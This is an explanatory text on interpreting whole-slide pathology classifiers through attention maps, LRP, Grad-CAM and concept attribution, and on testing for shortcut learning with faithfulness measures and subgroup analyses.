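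This map leaves out the attention weights, so a very bright tile may have contributed almost nothing to the slide's score. It also has no natural zero, because every tile's value includes the constant b. If b is large, even a tile with a score of zero gets a probability far from 0.5. The values therefore rank the tiles but don't show which are evidence for the label and which are evidence against it.

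Transformers pose a further problem because the tiles' vectors influence one another before pooling. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a head and neck cancer slide scored by a transformer trained to detect human papillomavirus (HPV). The model scored the slide close to 0, but scored each tile on its own between 0.95 and 0.97. A map of those tile scores would be almost uniform and would not show why the slide scored so low.

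Bonnaffé and colleagues combine attention and prediction scores in a prediction-attention-weighted map, or PAW map. The map shows prediction scores only for tiles whose attention is in the top quarter for that slide, and leaves the rest blank. Despite its name, it does not multiply attention by prediction. Among the tiles shown, red means a high prediction score and blue means a low one. In one of their prostate samples, the map divided a high-attention area into a half with more normal-looking tissue and a half with tumour.

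On the three-tile slide, only the lymphocyte tile would pass the threshold. The PAW map would correctly colour it as evidence against MSI, but would hide the tumour tile, which contributed most. This problem is less extreme on a real slide with thousands of tiles, but many moderately weighted tiles can still together contribute more than a few heavily weighted ones.

The prediction scores in the PAW map also come from a separate tile classifier. Bonnaffé and colleagues trained it together with the encoder on the 16 tiles with the highest attention in each sample, then retrained the slide classifier on the improved vectors. The two classifiers share an encoder but can still differ on a tile, in which case the colour shows the tile classifier's prediction, not the tile's effect on the slide score.

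### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes signed contributions even for networks with no simple formula for them. It starts from the output score and works backwards one layer at a time. Each unit in the network has a share of the score, its relevance, and divides this share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one supplied. If q_ij is the amount that unit i supplied to unit j, then unit i receives

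r_i = Σ_j [q_ij / (q_1j + q_2j + …)] × r_j.

LRP keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the tiles add up to the score. Hense and colleagues adapted the method to MIL by treating the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Entry d of tile k's vector then receives a fraction a_k h_kd / z_d of the relevance of z_d, which is entry d of the slide vector. In the linear model with b = 0, z_d has relevance u_d z_d, so entry d of tile k's vector receives a_k u_d h_kd. Summing over the entries gives tile k a relevance of a_k t_k. For the three-tile slide, LRP would therefore return exactly +0.40, −0.35 and +0.01.

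For such a simple model, multiplying two numbers serves the same purpose as LRP. LRP becomes useful in a transformer because it can trace the score back through the layers that mix the tiles' vectors. Its maps usually show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue, with values near zero for tiles that did not affect the score.

On the HPV slide, the LRP map was red along the edge of the tumour, where a pathologist found a higher density of lymphocytes, and blue over a larger area inside it. Red marked evidence for HPV and blue marked evidence against it. The evidence against HPV was stronger overall, so the model wrongly classified the tumour as HPV-negative. (One passage in the paper calls this error a false positive, but that does not fit a score near 0.) The attention map did not distinguish between the two areas.

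Treating the attention weights as fixed is a simplification, because LRP then divides up the score without explaining why the lymphocyte tile received a weight of 0.7 and the tumour tile 0.2. If lymphocytes affect the score mainly by drawing weight away from the tumour, their relevance will understate their influence, as in the example where removing them raised the score by 1.31.

### What a map can show inside a tile

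All of these methods can work from the tiles' feature vectors, without the encoder that produced them, so they give one value per tile. At ×20 magnification, a tile of 256 by 256 pixels is about 128 micrometres wide, enough for a row of a dozen lymphocytes.

Suppose a tile contains both tumour cells and lymphocytes and contributes +0.30. The encoder may have responded to the tumour nuclei, to the lymphocytes, or to lymphocytes lying among tumour cells, and the tile would be the same colour in all three cases. This is a problem for MSI because the lymphocytes most strongly associated with it lie directly on the cancer cells, and no tile of this size can isolate them.

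Bonnaffé and colleagues overlay their maps on outlines of the cell nuclei so that each nucleus has a colour, and suggest that the result indicates which cell population contributes most. The overlay makes the maps look more detailed than they are, because the model scores only whole tiles. Each nucleus's colour comes from multiplying the tile's value by the outline, so every nucleus in a tile gets the same value, whether it belongs to a tumour cell or a lymphocyte.

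Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, can give some detail within a tile. It suits convolutional networks, which process an image into a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid whose values are high where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the gradients of the chosen class to weight the last of these maps, as *EVO-LRP* (2025) summarises it. A gradient measures how fast the score would change if a value in the grid changed slightly. The software averages the gradients over each feature map m to get a coefficient α_m, and then computes for every grid cell (i, j)

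L_ij = max(0, α₁A¹_ij + α₂A²_ij + …),

where Aᵐ_ij is the value of feature map m in that cell. It enlarges the grid to the size of the tile and lays it over the image. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, note that developers can also stitch the maps of neighbouring tiles together to cover a whole slide.

A bright area in a Grad-CAM heatmap contains patterns that raise the class score, at least for small changes in those patterns. Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero. For example, suppose a heatmap cell has a value of 3 on a feature map that responds to lymphocytes, with a coefficient of −0.2, and a value of 1 on a feature map that responds to tumour nuclei, with a coefficient of +0.4. The sum is −0.2, so the cell appears blank, just like one over empty glass. Seeing the evidence against a label requires a second heatmap,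 computed for the opposite class.

Heatmap detail is also limited because many standard networks reduce a tile of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 by 7. Tiles in the workflow of El Nahhas and colleagues are roughly 255 micrometres wide, so each grid cell would be about 36 micrometres across. This could separate a cluster of lymphocytes from a neighbouring tumour gland, but not a lymphocyte from the cancer cell it touches.

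### Naming the features behind a score

Even a precise heatmap shows only where the evidence is, and someone still has to decide what is visible there. It also doesn't show how the model combined evidence from different regions. Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *Symb-xMIL* by testing how well a model's behaviour fits readable rules.

Concept attribution expresses a score in terms of named features. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called SCOPE. It uses a vision-language model, which converts images and phrases into vectors in the same space, so that an image of necrosis should lie near the word "necrosis". Its concepts are 989 terms for visible features, taken from the captions of educational pathology videos. The developers left out diagnoses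 such as "carcinoma" because they would have given away the answer.

SCOPE first computes the usual attention-weighted average of the tile vectors. It then looks for a small set of terms whose vectors, in non-negative amounts, add up to something close to that average. The default setting gives about 25 terms per slide. Because the output layer is linear, the slide score splits into

s = v₁(u·c₁) + v₂(u·c₂) + … + ρ + b,

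where c_m is the vector of term m, v_m the amount of it in the slide, and ρ the part of the score that the terms do not capture. If "lymphoid infiltrate" has an amount of 0.3 and u·c is +2, the term contributes +0.6. A negative u·c would make its contribution negative, so the terms have signs even though their amounts don't. Finally, the software averages the contributions over many slides, and a language model turns the strongest into a few sentences.

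A list of terms can look convincing even when the residual ρ makes up most of the score, so ρ is easy to overlook. When Lazard and colleagues dropped ρ and classified from the terms alone, AUROC fell by only about 0.02 on average across seven tasks. The terms therefore contain most of the information needed to rank slides, although the thresholds for calling a slide positive need recalibrating.

It is less certain that SCOPE's terms are the right ones. Its developers compared its descriptions of 11 tumour classes with descriptions from the literature that a pathologist had checked. The F1 score combines the share of SCOPE's claims that were correct with the share of known features that it found, and is 1 for a perfect match. SCOPE averaged 0.50, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. For colorectal tumours with high MSI, it scored 0.43, and only 0.27 on 73 slides from another collection.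 A language model marked the descriptions, but its marks agreed closely with a pathologist's on those that both assessed.

The quality of the descriptions depended heavily on the encoder. With each of three vision-language models, the classifiers had an average AUROC above 0.86, but the descriptions scored 0.50 with one model and 0.27 and 0.22 with the other two, so an accurate classifier can have a poor description. In some cases, unrelated terms had nearly identical vectors, so the software could easily substitute one for the other.

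SCOPE also cannot represent how features are arranged across the slide, as Lazard and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging the tile vectors discards their positions. A term such as "intraepithelial lymphocytes" can describe an arrangement inside one tile, but two slides with the same tiles would get the same description even if the inflamed tiles formed a band around the tumour in one and lay scattered through distant tissue in the other.

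### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a pathologist. Innani and colleagues, who surveyed more than 100 studies for a taxonomy published in August 2026, distinguish two closely related properties, either of which an explanation can have without the other. An explanation has "causal validity" if changing a region it highlights changes the prediction, and "causability" if it helps an expert form a clinically meaningful understanding.

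The attention map of the three-tile slide looks plausible but is misleading, because the brightest tissue is what a pathologist would expect for MSI, yet it lowered the score. If a model relies on pen marks or the edge of the tissue, a faithful map will look wrong because it shows the model's error. A developer who switched to a method with more sensible-looking maps would lose that warning, so judging maps by appearance risks selecting the method that best hides a shortcut.

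Software can measure a heatmap's faithfulness without a pathologist, using a procedure that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call patch flipping. It ranks a slide's tiles by their map values and divides them into 100 groups. It removes the groups one at a time, starting with the highest values, and records the model's output after each removal. Then it repeats the process, starting with the lowest values. If the map is faithful, the output falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, and the area between the two curves measures its faithfulness.

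The three-tile slide shows how an attention map can fail. Removing the map's brightest tile, the lymphocytes, raises the score from 0.06 to 1.37, although removing supporting evidence should lower it. On the LRP map, the tumour tile has the highest value, and removing it lowers the score to about −0.43.

Hense and colleagues had earlier run only the first half of this procedure, on correctly classified slides. Two of their tasks were to predict biomarkers, HPV in head and neck cancer and mutations in the gene *TP53* in lung adenocarcinoma. The table gives the average area under the curve, where lower is better.

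| Order of removal | HPV, attention pooling | *TP53*, attention pooling | HPV, transformer | *TP53*, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Single-tile score | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

For HPV, attention was hardly better than a random order. It was somewhat informative for *TP53*, but much less so than LRP. Single-tile scores came close to LRP in the attention-pooling models but did much worse in the transformers, as expected, because single-tile scoring ignores context.

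The larger benchmark by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues covers 60 combinations of dataset, encoder and model type. Single-tile scores, LRP and integrated gradients, a method that multiplies averaged gradients by the input, were clearly more faithful than attention in almost all settings. Attention generally fell into the same group as random values, though it did relatively better in classification than in survival prediction or regression. Many of the same researchers developed the LRP method, so an independent replication would be useful, although their benchmark found single-tile scores, not LRP, to be the best choice for regression and for one of the three model types.

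*GCE-MIL* (2026) reports that existing attention-based methods fail tests of whether the highlighted tiles are sufficient and necessary for the prediction. One reason may be redundancy, which *ReaMIL* (2026) lists among the known problems of attention. If hundreds of tiles show the same pattern, the prediction can stay the same when the brightest ones are removed. Removing or replacing chosen tissue and rerunning the model is a stronger test than any map. Using this test, *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* found that attention maps often highlight regions with no direct influence on the prediction.

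The SCOPE scores compare a description with the literature on a tumour class, so they are closer to a measure of plausibility. If a classifier relied on a shortcut and SCOPE described it perfectly, the description would score badly because the shortcut would not be in the reference text. A low score can result from a poor description, an unusual set of slides or a classifier that uses the wrong features.

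Innani and colleagues recommend publishing at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based map together and describing where they disagree. Disagreement suggests that one method has produced an artefact or that the model's behaviour is hard to summarise. If the maps agree, the highlighted tissue is more likely to affect the score, but it could still be a shortcut, because tissue that the model uses as a shortcut should also be bright on every faithful map.

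## What heatmap inspection has revealed and what it cannot settle

Papers on biomarker classifiers often support the model by reporting what pathologists saw in the bright parts of its heatmaps. The developers choose some slides, and software cuts out the tiles with the highest values and sometimes the lowest. A pathologist identifies what the tiles contain, such as lymphocytes, mucus or poorly formed glands, and the developers compare these features with what is known about the biomarker. If the two match, the developers tend to conclude that the model has learned meaningful biology.

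How much this procedure can reveal depends largely on whether a pathologist would recognise a wrong answer on sight.

### Errors that are visible in a map

The best case for inspection comes from an early study of a simpler task, telling tumour from other tissue. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) trained networks on small patches of melanoma, breast cancer and lung cancer. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to map relevance for single pixels, which is much finer than one value per tile. They examined three kinds of bias, two of which they had created themselves.

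Hägele and colleagues also studied one bias they had not created themselves. It affected a whole dataset of 2,116 breast cancer patches, each labelled according to only the cell at its centre. A network trained on these patches did well on test patches, which had the same flaw, but it sometimes missed cancer cells away from the centre. The heatmaps showed why: relevance was concentrated in the middle of the patch. When they trained a second network on random crops, so that the labelled cell was not always in the middle, the relevance spread out and the AUROC improved by 5%, which they call a trend.

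To create a bias tied to one class, researchers painted a 5-by-5-pixel square into the corner of every cancer patch, in a colour close to that of the stain. The network reached 100% accuracy on test patches with the same square. The square was hardly visible in some patches but obvious on the heatmap.

The last bias came from removing all necrosis (dead tissue) from the melanoma training set, as an annotator might if they considered it irrelevant. The resulting network mistook large areas of necrosis for cancer, and half of the measured necrotic regions had positive average relevance. A network trained with necrosis included distinguished it from cancer.

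The heatmaps also revealed a problem that nobody had introduced deliberately. A pathologist had labelled the individual cells in five large areas of melanoma, two of which contained tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes. The network had given the lymphocytes a small positive relevance, as if they were weak evidence of cancer. Without those two areas, the AUROC for identifying cancer cells by their relevance rose to 0.94. Hägele and colleagues warn that if most tumour samples contain lymphocytes and most normal samples do not, a classifier may learn to detect lymphocytes instead of cancer cells.

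In all of these cases, the pathologist could recognise the error because a coloured square cannot be a sign of cancer and a lymphocyte is not a cancer cell. But no one can mark the correct cells for MSI or PD-L1 on an H&E slide, so lymphocytes highlighted in a heatmap might be either an error or a discovery.

### A blinded reading of MSI tiles

Saillard, Dubois and colleagues (2023) report one of the more careful inspections of a biomarker classifier in *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*. MSIntuit is a commercial classifier that rules out MSI in some colorectal cancers so that only the remaining patients need the standard test. Its developers evaluated it on 600 consecutive patients from France. Five pathologists (four, according to a figure caption) then examined 400 tiles without knowing their scores. Half were the tiles most predictive of MSI,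 and half were those most predictive of its absence. The article does not state how many slides the tiles came from.

| Feature | Tiles most predictive of MSI | Tiles most predictive of no MSI |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | 70% | 60% |
| Inflammation | 50% | 13% |
| Mucin | 28% | 6% |
| Normal glands | 4% | 26% |

Blinding matters because a pathologist who knows that a tile scored high for MSI may look harder for lymphocytes. Without the comparison group, the 50% would be hard to interpret. Reviewing the extreme tiles suits MSIntuit unusually well because the model scores every tile but passes only the ten highest and ten lowest to its final layers, so those tiles determine the result.

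The reading is therefore good evidence that inflamed tiles tend to receive high MSI scores. Some of the inflammation was a context cue in the strict sense, because it lay outside the tumour in 25% of the regions predictive of MSI. Saillard and colleagues suggest that this may be why the model did better on whole slides than on tumour tissue alone.

Inspecting the tiles does not show whether the model uses these features well. Mucin, a slimy material that some tumours secrete, is a plausible cue because tumours with a lot of it are over-represented among those with MSI, but it also caused false positives. Saillard and colleagues had slides from several tissue blocks for 200 of the tumours, and specificity was 15 percentage points higher when they chose the slide with the least mucin rather than the one with the most. No one could have discovered this from the tiles alone, because a mucin tile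 from a tumour without MSI can look much like one from a tumour with it.

One pathologist also reviewed the four patients with MSI whom the model had missed. Their tumours had well-formed glands and none of the patterns known to accompany MSI. Four cases are few, but this is what one would expect if the model relied mostly on those patterns to detect MSI.

MSPath is a scoring system that combines the patient's age and the tumour's position, type and grade with two signs of a lymphocyte response. On 202 patients, it had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.88 for MSIntuit. Adding MSPath to MSIntuit raised specificity from 0.45 to 0.67, while sensitivity fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. MSIntuit therefore uses information that these features, as pathologists score them, do not capture. A list of visible features cannot show whether it measures the same features more finely or uses something that none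 of the readers named.

Inspecting a classifier's mistakes can be more informative than inspecting its successes. *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2022 review, reports that the MSI detector of Echle and co-workers gave high scores to poorly differentiated tumour, but also gave false MSI scores to necrotic and lymphocyte-infiltrated areas. On a correctly classified slide, high scores in the same infiltrated areas would have seemed to confirm that the detector was working properly.

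### Lymphocytes in a PD-L1 classifier

Many inspections are less formal. In *Multiple instance learning-based prediction of programmed death-ligand 1 (PD-L1) expression*, Da, Yang and colleagues (2025) predicted PD-L1 status in breast cancer from H&E slides. They trained on 93 patients from two centres in southern China. Their best model had an AUROC of 0.833 on 41 other patients from those centres and 0.799 on 58 patients from Tibet. To interpret it, they drew attention maps and displayed the five patches with the highest and lowest prediction scores for surgical and biopsy samples.

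The high-scoring patches contained tumour nuclei with prominent nucleoli (dark spots inside the nucleus), infiltrating lymphocytes, and growth patterns that the researchers call high-grade. They do not report how many patches had each feature, who read the patches, or whether that person knew the scores.

Da and colleagues write that these features agree with previous studies, but the work they cite mostly links such features to a poor outlook in solid tumours, not to whether the tumour carries PD-L1. For the high-grade growth patterns, they cite two classifications of lung cancer, so part of the agreement is with the biology of a different organ from the one they studied.

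The label also makes the lymphocytes hard to interpret. A tumour counted as PD-L1-positive if it had a combined positive score (which includes immune cells) of at least 1 with one antibody, or a tumour proportion score of at least 1 with the other. The lymphocytes in a bright patch may therefore have counted towards the label for some patients but not others, and the patches would look the same in both cases.

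In triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the two hormone receptors and the protein HER2, the models tended to classify patients as PD-L1 positive. On a public set of these tumours, the best model had a specificity below 0.5. Da and colleagues suspect that this bias arose because positives outnumbered negatives in the training set. A model that relied on lymphocytes as a sign of PD-L1 would make similar errors, because triple-negative tumours often have stroma rich in lymphocytes. The published patches are compatible with both explanations.

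### Treatment-response models

Researchers have also found lymphocytes in heatmaps without looking for them. Sitnikova, Fayzullin and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Vision for Predicting the Efficacy of Neoadjuvant Therapy in Breast Cancer*, reviewed models that predict how a tumour will respond to drugs given before surgery. These models usually predict complete response, meaning that no invasive cancer remains in the breast or armpit lymph nodes. Complete response is an outcome, not a biomarker, but the classifiers and heatmaps are of the same kind as those used for biomarkers.

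In *Deep learning with biopsy whole slide images for pretreatment prediction*, Li, Li and colleagues built a model around tumour and stroma, sorting tiles from 874 patients into those with mostly cancer cells, those with mostly stromal cells, and others. Yet according to Sitnikova and colleagues, regions with infiltrating or clustered lymphocytes drew the most attention. In another study, Guo, Chen and co-workers selected areas with prominent invasive tumour, and the most informative ones were rich in lymphocytes. A third group had a network score the stroma alone and found that stroma with many lymphocytes was associated with a complete response, while stroma dominated by collagen was associated with resistance.

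The models have probably found a real predictor in lymphocytes. Lymphocytes emerged without being the object of the study, and pathologists already regard them as a good sign before this kind of treatment.

The review also shows that the naming step can be imprecise, because it describes two of these models differently in different chapters. In the chapter on lymphocytes, the model of Li and colleagues gave most attention to lymphocytes, but in the chapter on tumour cells it relied mainly on cleared spaces around tumour cells, dividing cells and irregular nuclei. Similarly, the most informative areas for the model of Guo, Chen and co-workers are described as rich in lymphocytes in one chapter and full of invasive carcinoma in the other. Both descriptions may be correct, since one tile can contain all of these features, but then the account of what the model uses depends on the topic of the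 chapter.

### When a correlated trait produces the same picture

The reasoning behind most inspections is that a model is sound if its map highlights lymphocytes, because lymphocytes are known to go with the biomarker. The breast cancer models show one way this reasoning can fail. Sitnikova and colleagues cite a study in which complete responses occurred in 40% of HER2-positive tumours but only 8% of luminal B tumours, which are a hormone-sensitive type. They also note that lymphocyte-rich stroma is typical of HER2-positive tumours, while collagen and fibroblasts (the cells that make it) dominate in hormone-sensitive ones.

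A hypothetical group has 100 patients of each type, with these response rates. In this group, 60% of the HER2-positive tumours and 20% of the luminal B tumours are rich in lymphocytes, but within each type, lymphocyte-rich tumours respond at the same rate as the others.

| | Responders | Non-responders |
|---|---|---|
| HER2-positive | 40 | 60 |
| Luminal B | 8 | 92 |
| Rich in lymphocytes, both types together | about 26 of 48 (53%) | about 54 of 152 (36%) |

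A classifier trained on all 200 patients would learn that lymphocytes predict a response. Its maps would highlight lymphocytes in responders, and pathologists would recognise them as a known good sign, even though they indicated only the type of tumour. The review reports that, in reality, lymphocytes do predict response within HER2-positive and triple-negative tumours, but not in those with oestrogen receptors. Highlighted lymphocytes could therefore be a valid reason for a prediction in some patients but a poor one in others.

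### Selected examples

The choice of slides shown can make a poor model look good. *Predicting Neoadjuvant Chemotherapy Response in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer Using Pre-Treatment Histopathologic Images* (2025) illustrates its attention map with a correctly classified case, which is natural for a figure because readers want to see the method working.

The invented classifier described earlier calls a colorectal tumour MSI-positive whenever it is rich in lymphocytes. At the first hospital, it made 105 correct positive calls and about 128 false ones. If its developers inspected only the correct calls, all 105 heatmaps would show bright lymphocytes in a tumour with MSI, consistent with known biology, even though more than half of the classifier's positive calls were wrong. The false positives would produce the same kind of map, and the 45 missed tumours would have no lymphocytes to highlight.

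Looking only at the top tiles is also selective. The five brightest tiles on a slide with 10,000 are only one in every 2,000. They show what the model responds to most strongly, which may differ from what decides a typical case.

### Known biology that fits almost anything

For many biomarkers, the list of known visual features is long and partly vague. *Calibration-Aware Patient-Level Prediction of Source-Defined MSIMUT Status in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) mentions lymphocytes, mucinous differentiation, "architectural heterogeneity" and variation in the tissue around the tumour as possible signs of MSI. The last two are so broad that at least one would apply to almost any tumour tile.

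Even when each feature is precisely defined, checking for several makes a chance match more likely. Suppose a pathologist checks tiles for six features, each of which occurs independently in 30% of all tiles. The chance that a random tile has none of them is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so about 88% of random tiles would have at least one feature that matches the literature. Without comparison tiles, the pathologist cannot distinguish these chance matches from a real finding.

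The literature may also support opposite findings. Sitnikova and colleagues cite a study in which a high proportion of stroma was associated with a good prognosis in one hormone-sensitive type of breast cancer and a poor one in triple-negative cancer, and had no effect in HER2-positive cancer. Whichever way a model used stroma, its developers could find a result to cite. A comparison with known biology is convincing only if the developers write down beforehand which features they expect and which would count against the model.

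### What pathologists' preferences measure

Researchers can also ask pathologists which map they find best, instead of asking what a map contains. *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* does this for CytoMap, a method that colours small squares within a tile by their attention. The two tasks were finding dividing cells, where a square is about the size of a single cell, and predicting HER2 status in breast cancer. Eight pathologists from Germany and China, four senior and four junior, ranked three maps for each of 25 cases by biological relevance. They saw the maps in random order without their names.

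CytoMap came first in 86% of the senior pathologists' rankings and 97% of the junior pathologists'. Ordinary attention maps were usually second and Grad-CAM third. The two groups put 98% of the pairs of maps in the same order for dividing cells and 87% for HER2.

Blinding kept the pathologists from favouring a method by name, but they could still be influenced by how the maps looked. CytoMap smooths the values and removes the low ones, which makes its maps neater without changing the underlying model. The three maps also came from different models. Grad-CAM was applied to an older convolutional network, the attention maps came from the foundation model UNI, and CytoMap used its developers' own model. If UNI relied on different tissue from the other models, an accurate map of it should look different, and a pathologist might rank it lower for that reason.

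The ranking is a fair measure of which heatmap pathologists find most relevant and easiest to relate to cells. That is useful, because a heatmap has to be readable, but the ranking does not measure whether the highlighted cells determined the prediction. For dividing cells, relevance and correctness are at least close, because a pathologist can see whether a highlighted cell is dividing. HER2, however, is a membrane protein that normally requires its own stain. On an H&E image, a pathologist can judge whether the heatmap highlights tumour cells, but not whether those cells look the way they do because of HER2.

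In a second part of the study, one pathologist rated heatmaps for HER2 from 1 to 3 while viewing the HER2 stain alongside them. This made it possible to sort the model's errors by apparent cause.

| Apparent cause | Share of errors reviewed |
|---|---|
| Attention on a mixture of tumour and background | 46% |
| Attention on tissue that was not cancer | 39% |
| Attention on the right tissue, but a wrong prediction | 15% |

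Inspection revealed that stroma, artefacts and other non-cancerous tissue accompanied most of the errors, as the first two rows show. In the cases in the last row, a pathologist who saw only the map would have had no reason to doubt the result. The ratings for clinical usefulness also stayed relatively high when the prediction was wrong. The developers see this as a strength because the maps help explain errors, but it also means that a pathologist cannot use how useful a map seems to decide whether to trust the prediction.

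A heatmap may not reveal flaws in how the data were split. The developers divided the HER2 patches at random between training and testing, following the dataset's own protocol, so patches from one patient could end up in both sets. A model can then gain accuracy by recognising tissue from patients in the training set, and its heatmap may still be centred on tumour cells.

### Why inspection is still worth doing

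Defenders of heatmap inspection can reply that it was never meant as proof, and that it takes little effort and catches gross errors that accuracy figures miss. Hägele and colleagues make this case well. To detect a bias that affects an entire dataset from performance alone, a developer needs a second labelled dataset without the bias, which may take a pathologist months to prepare. A heatmap can reveal the bias in a single unlabelled image. They also suggest running a model on many unlabelled images and asking experts to annotate only those with clearly wrong heatmaps for the next round of training. This is a useful start, although, as they acknowledge, it finds only the tissue types that the current model gets wrong.

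The reply is right, and it implies that a bad map is much stronger evidence than a good one. A map that highlights a pen mark is a strong reason to stop, while one that highlights lymphocytes barely changes the odds that the model is sound. Suppose a developer thinks a new MSI model is equally likely to be sound or to merely count lymphocytes. If 90% of sound models and all lymphocyte counters would produce maps with bright lymphocytes, then seeing such a map lowers the probability that the model is sound from 50% to 47%.

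Developers can make inspection more informative with little extra work by drawing slides at random and including the model's errors, mixing the top tiles with random ones, keeping the readers blind to the scores, and reporting counts. Saillard and colleagues did several of these things, so their finding about inflammation is much firmer than that of Da and colleagues. Even so, their 50% figure would be the same whether the model responded to lymphocytes as an effect of MSI or as a companion of some other trait, such as high grade. Telling these explanations apart requires patients who have MSI without the other trait, or the trait without MSI.

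## Testing predictions within subgroups of patients

Large collections usually include some tumours with MSI that are not high-grade, and some high-grade tumours without MSI. Developers can use these tumours to check a finished classifier without retraining it. The subgroup test (stratification) divides patients by a suspected confounder and recomputes the AUROC in each group. If every tumour in a group has MSI, MSI cannot help to rank them, so an AUROC above 0.5 must come from something else. Developers can also compare the classifier with a simple baseline, such as the pathologist's grade, to see how much the image analysis adds.

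### A model that detects only MSI

*BRAF* mutations and MSI suit this test because they tend to occur together in colorectal cancer. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 tumours, 40% of those with MSI have a *BRAF* mutation, compared with 8% of the others.

| | *BRAF* mutation | No *BRAF* mutation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No MSI | 68 | 782 | 850 |
| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

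Suppose a classifier trained to predict *BRAF* mutations has learned to recognise MSI perfectly and nothing else. It gives every tumour with MSI the same high score and every other tumour the same low one. There are 128 × 872 = 111,616 pairs of one mutated and one unmutated tumour. In 46,920 of them, only the mutated tumour has MSI, so the model orders the pair correctly. In 6,120, only the unmutated tumour has MSI, and the order is wrong. The other 58,576 pairs are ties, which count as half:

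AUROC = (46,920 + 58,576/2) / 111,616 = 0.68.

Within either MSI group, patients with and without a *BRAF* mutation all have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.50. A hospital that treated high scores as positive *BRAF* results would get 150 positive calls, 90 of them wrong, and miss 68 of the 128 mutations.

A permutation test is another way to check this. It repeatedly shuffles the *BRAF* labels among patients and compares the model's AUROC on the real labels with its AUROCs on the shuffled ones. Shuffling across all 1,000 patients gives AUROCs near 0.5, compared with 0.68 for the real labels. But shuffling only between tumours with the same MSI status leaves the counts in the table unchanged, so the AUROC is 0.68 every time, the same as with the real labels. The test therefore gives no evidence that the model detects anything about *BRAF* beyond MSI.

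### *BRAF* predictions in real patients

In *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning*, Niehues, Quirke and colleagues (2023) ran subgroup tests on the colorectal classifiers whose heatmaps Boge and Mosig discussed. They used slides from QUASAR, a British trial with 2,190 patients. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Target | All patients | Within subgroups |
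|---|---|---|
| *BRAF* mutation | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.73 ± 0.06 with MSI; 0.66 ± 0.10 without MSI |
| MSI | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.15 with a *BRAF* mutation; 0.89 ± 0.06 without one |

In the large subgroups, those without the other alteration, the AUROC fell more for *BRAF* predictions than for MSI predictions. This would be expected if *BRAF* models rely on the appearance of MSI more than MSI models rely on the appearance of *BRAF* alterations. However, Niehues and colleagues trained a new model in each subgroup, so their test shows how much a model can learn about *BRAF* when MSI is no help, which is not quite how much the original model relied on MSI. At most 246 patients had MSI, and such a small training set would lower the AUROC by itself.

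They also conclude that *BRAF* status was not predictable in tumours without MSI. That seems too strong, since the interval of 0.56 to 0.76 is consistent with a weak signal.

The *BRAF* heatmaps also suggest that the model may use a context cue. Its attention was less confined to the tumour than the MSI model's, and it gave high attention and high *BRAF* scores to muscle infiltrated by lymphocytes. Niehues and colleagues consider confounding as one explanation. Another is that tissue outside the tumour is somewhat relevant to *BRAF*.

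Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, tested reliance on MSI more directly. They trained one transformer to predict many alterations, then examined its scores for 645 new patients separately by MSI status. Overall, the AUROC was 0.78 for *BRAF* and 0.86 for *RNF43*, another gene whose mutations often accompany MSI. In patients without MSI, AUROCs were only 0.60 to 0.70. The model tended to score mutated tumours without MSI too low and unmutated tumours with MSI too high. In one tumour with MSI but no *BRAF* mutation, it gave high scores for both MSI and *BRAF* mutation, and the two heatmaps highlighted similar areas.

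The same features had the opposite effect on predictions of *KRAS* mutations, which are less common in tumours with MSI. One tumour was packed with lymphocytes and had both MSI and a *KRAS* mutation. The model correctly predicted MSI but gave a low *KRAS* score, and the areas that raised the MSI score lowered the *KRAS* score.

Gustav and colleagues also trained a version of the model without MSI as a target. The AUROC for *BRAF* fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.76 in one group of test patients and from 0.83 to 0.82 in another. The effects of MSI remain visible in the slides when the MSI label is left out, and using them still helps the model predict the *BRAF* labels.

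### Four cancers and 8,221 patients

Dawood, Branson and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer, with 8,221 patients in total, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). They compared real classifiers with an ideal one that predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's effects on the tissue. Such a classifier should not depend on which other mutations a patient has.

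The real classifiers depended on linked biomarkers, grade and tumour mutational burden, and their performance often dropped substantially within groups of patients who shared one of these features. Even MSI in colorectal cancer, the best-established target in the field, became harder to predict when the researchers divided patients by linked molecular features. They recommend subgroup analysis and permutation testing before anyone uses such a system in routine care.

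For some tasks, a pathologist's grade did nearly as well as the image model. The University of Warwick's press release for the study, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, reports "accuracy" of just over 80% for the models and around 75% for grade alone. "Accuracy" can mean the share of correct calls or, loosely, the AUROC. Unlike the AUROC, the share of correct calls depends on how common the biomarker is. In the invented group, calling every tumour unmutated would be right 87% of the time. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, one of the researchers, argues that a model that does no better than grade has merely automated a shortcut.

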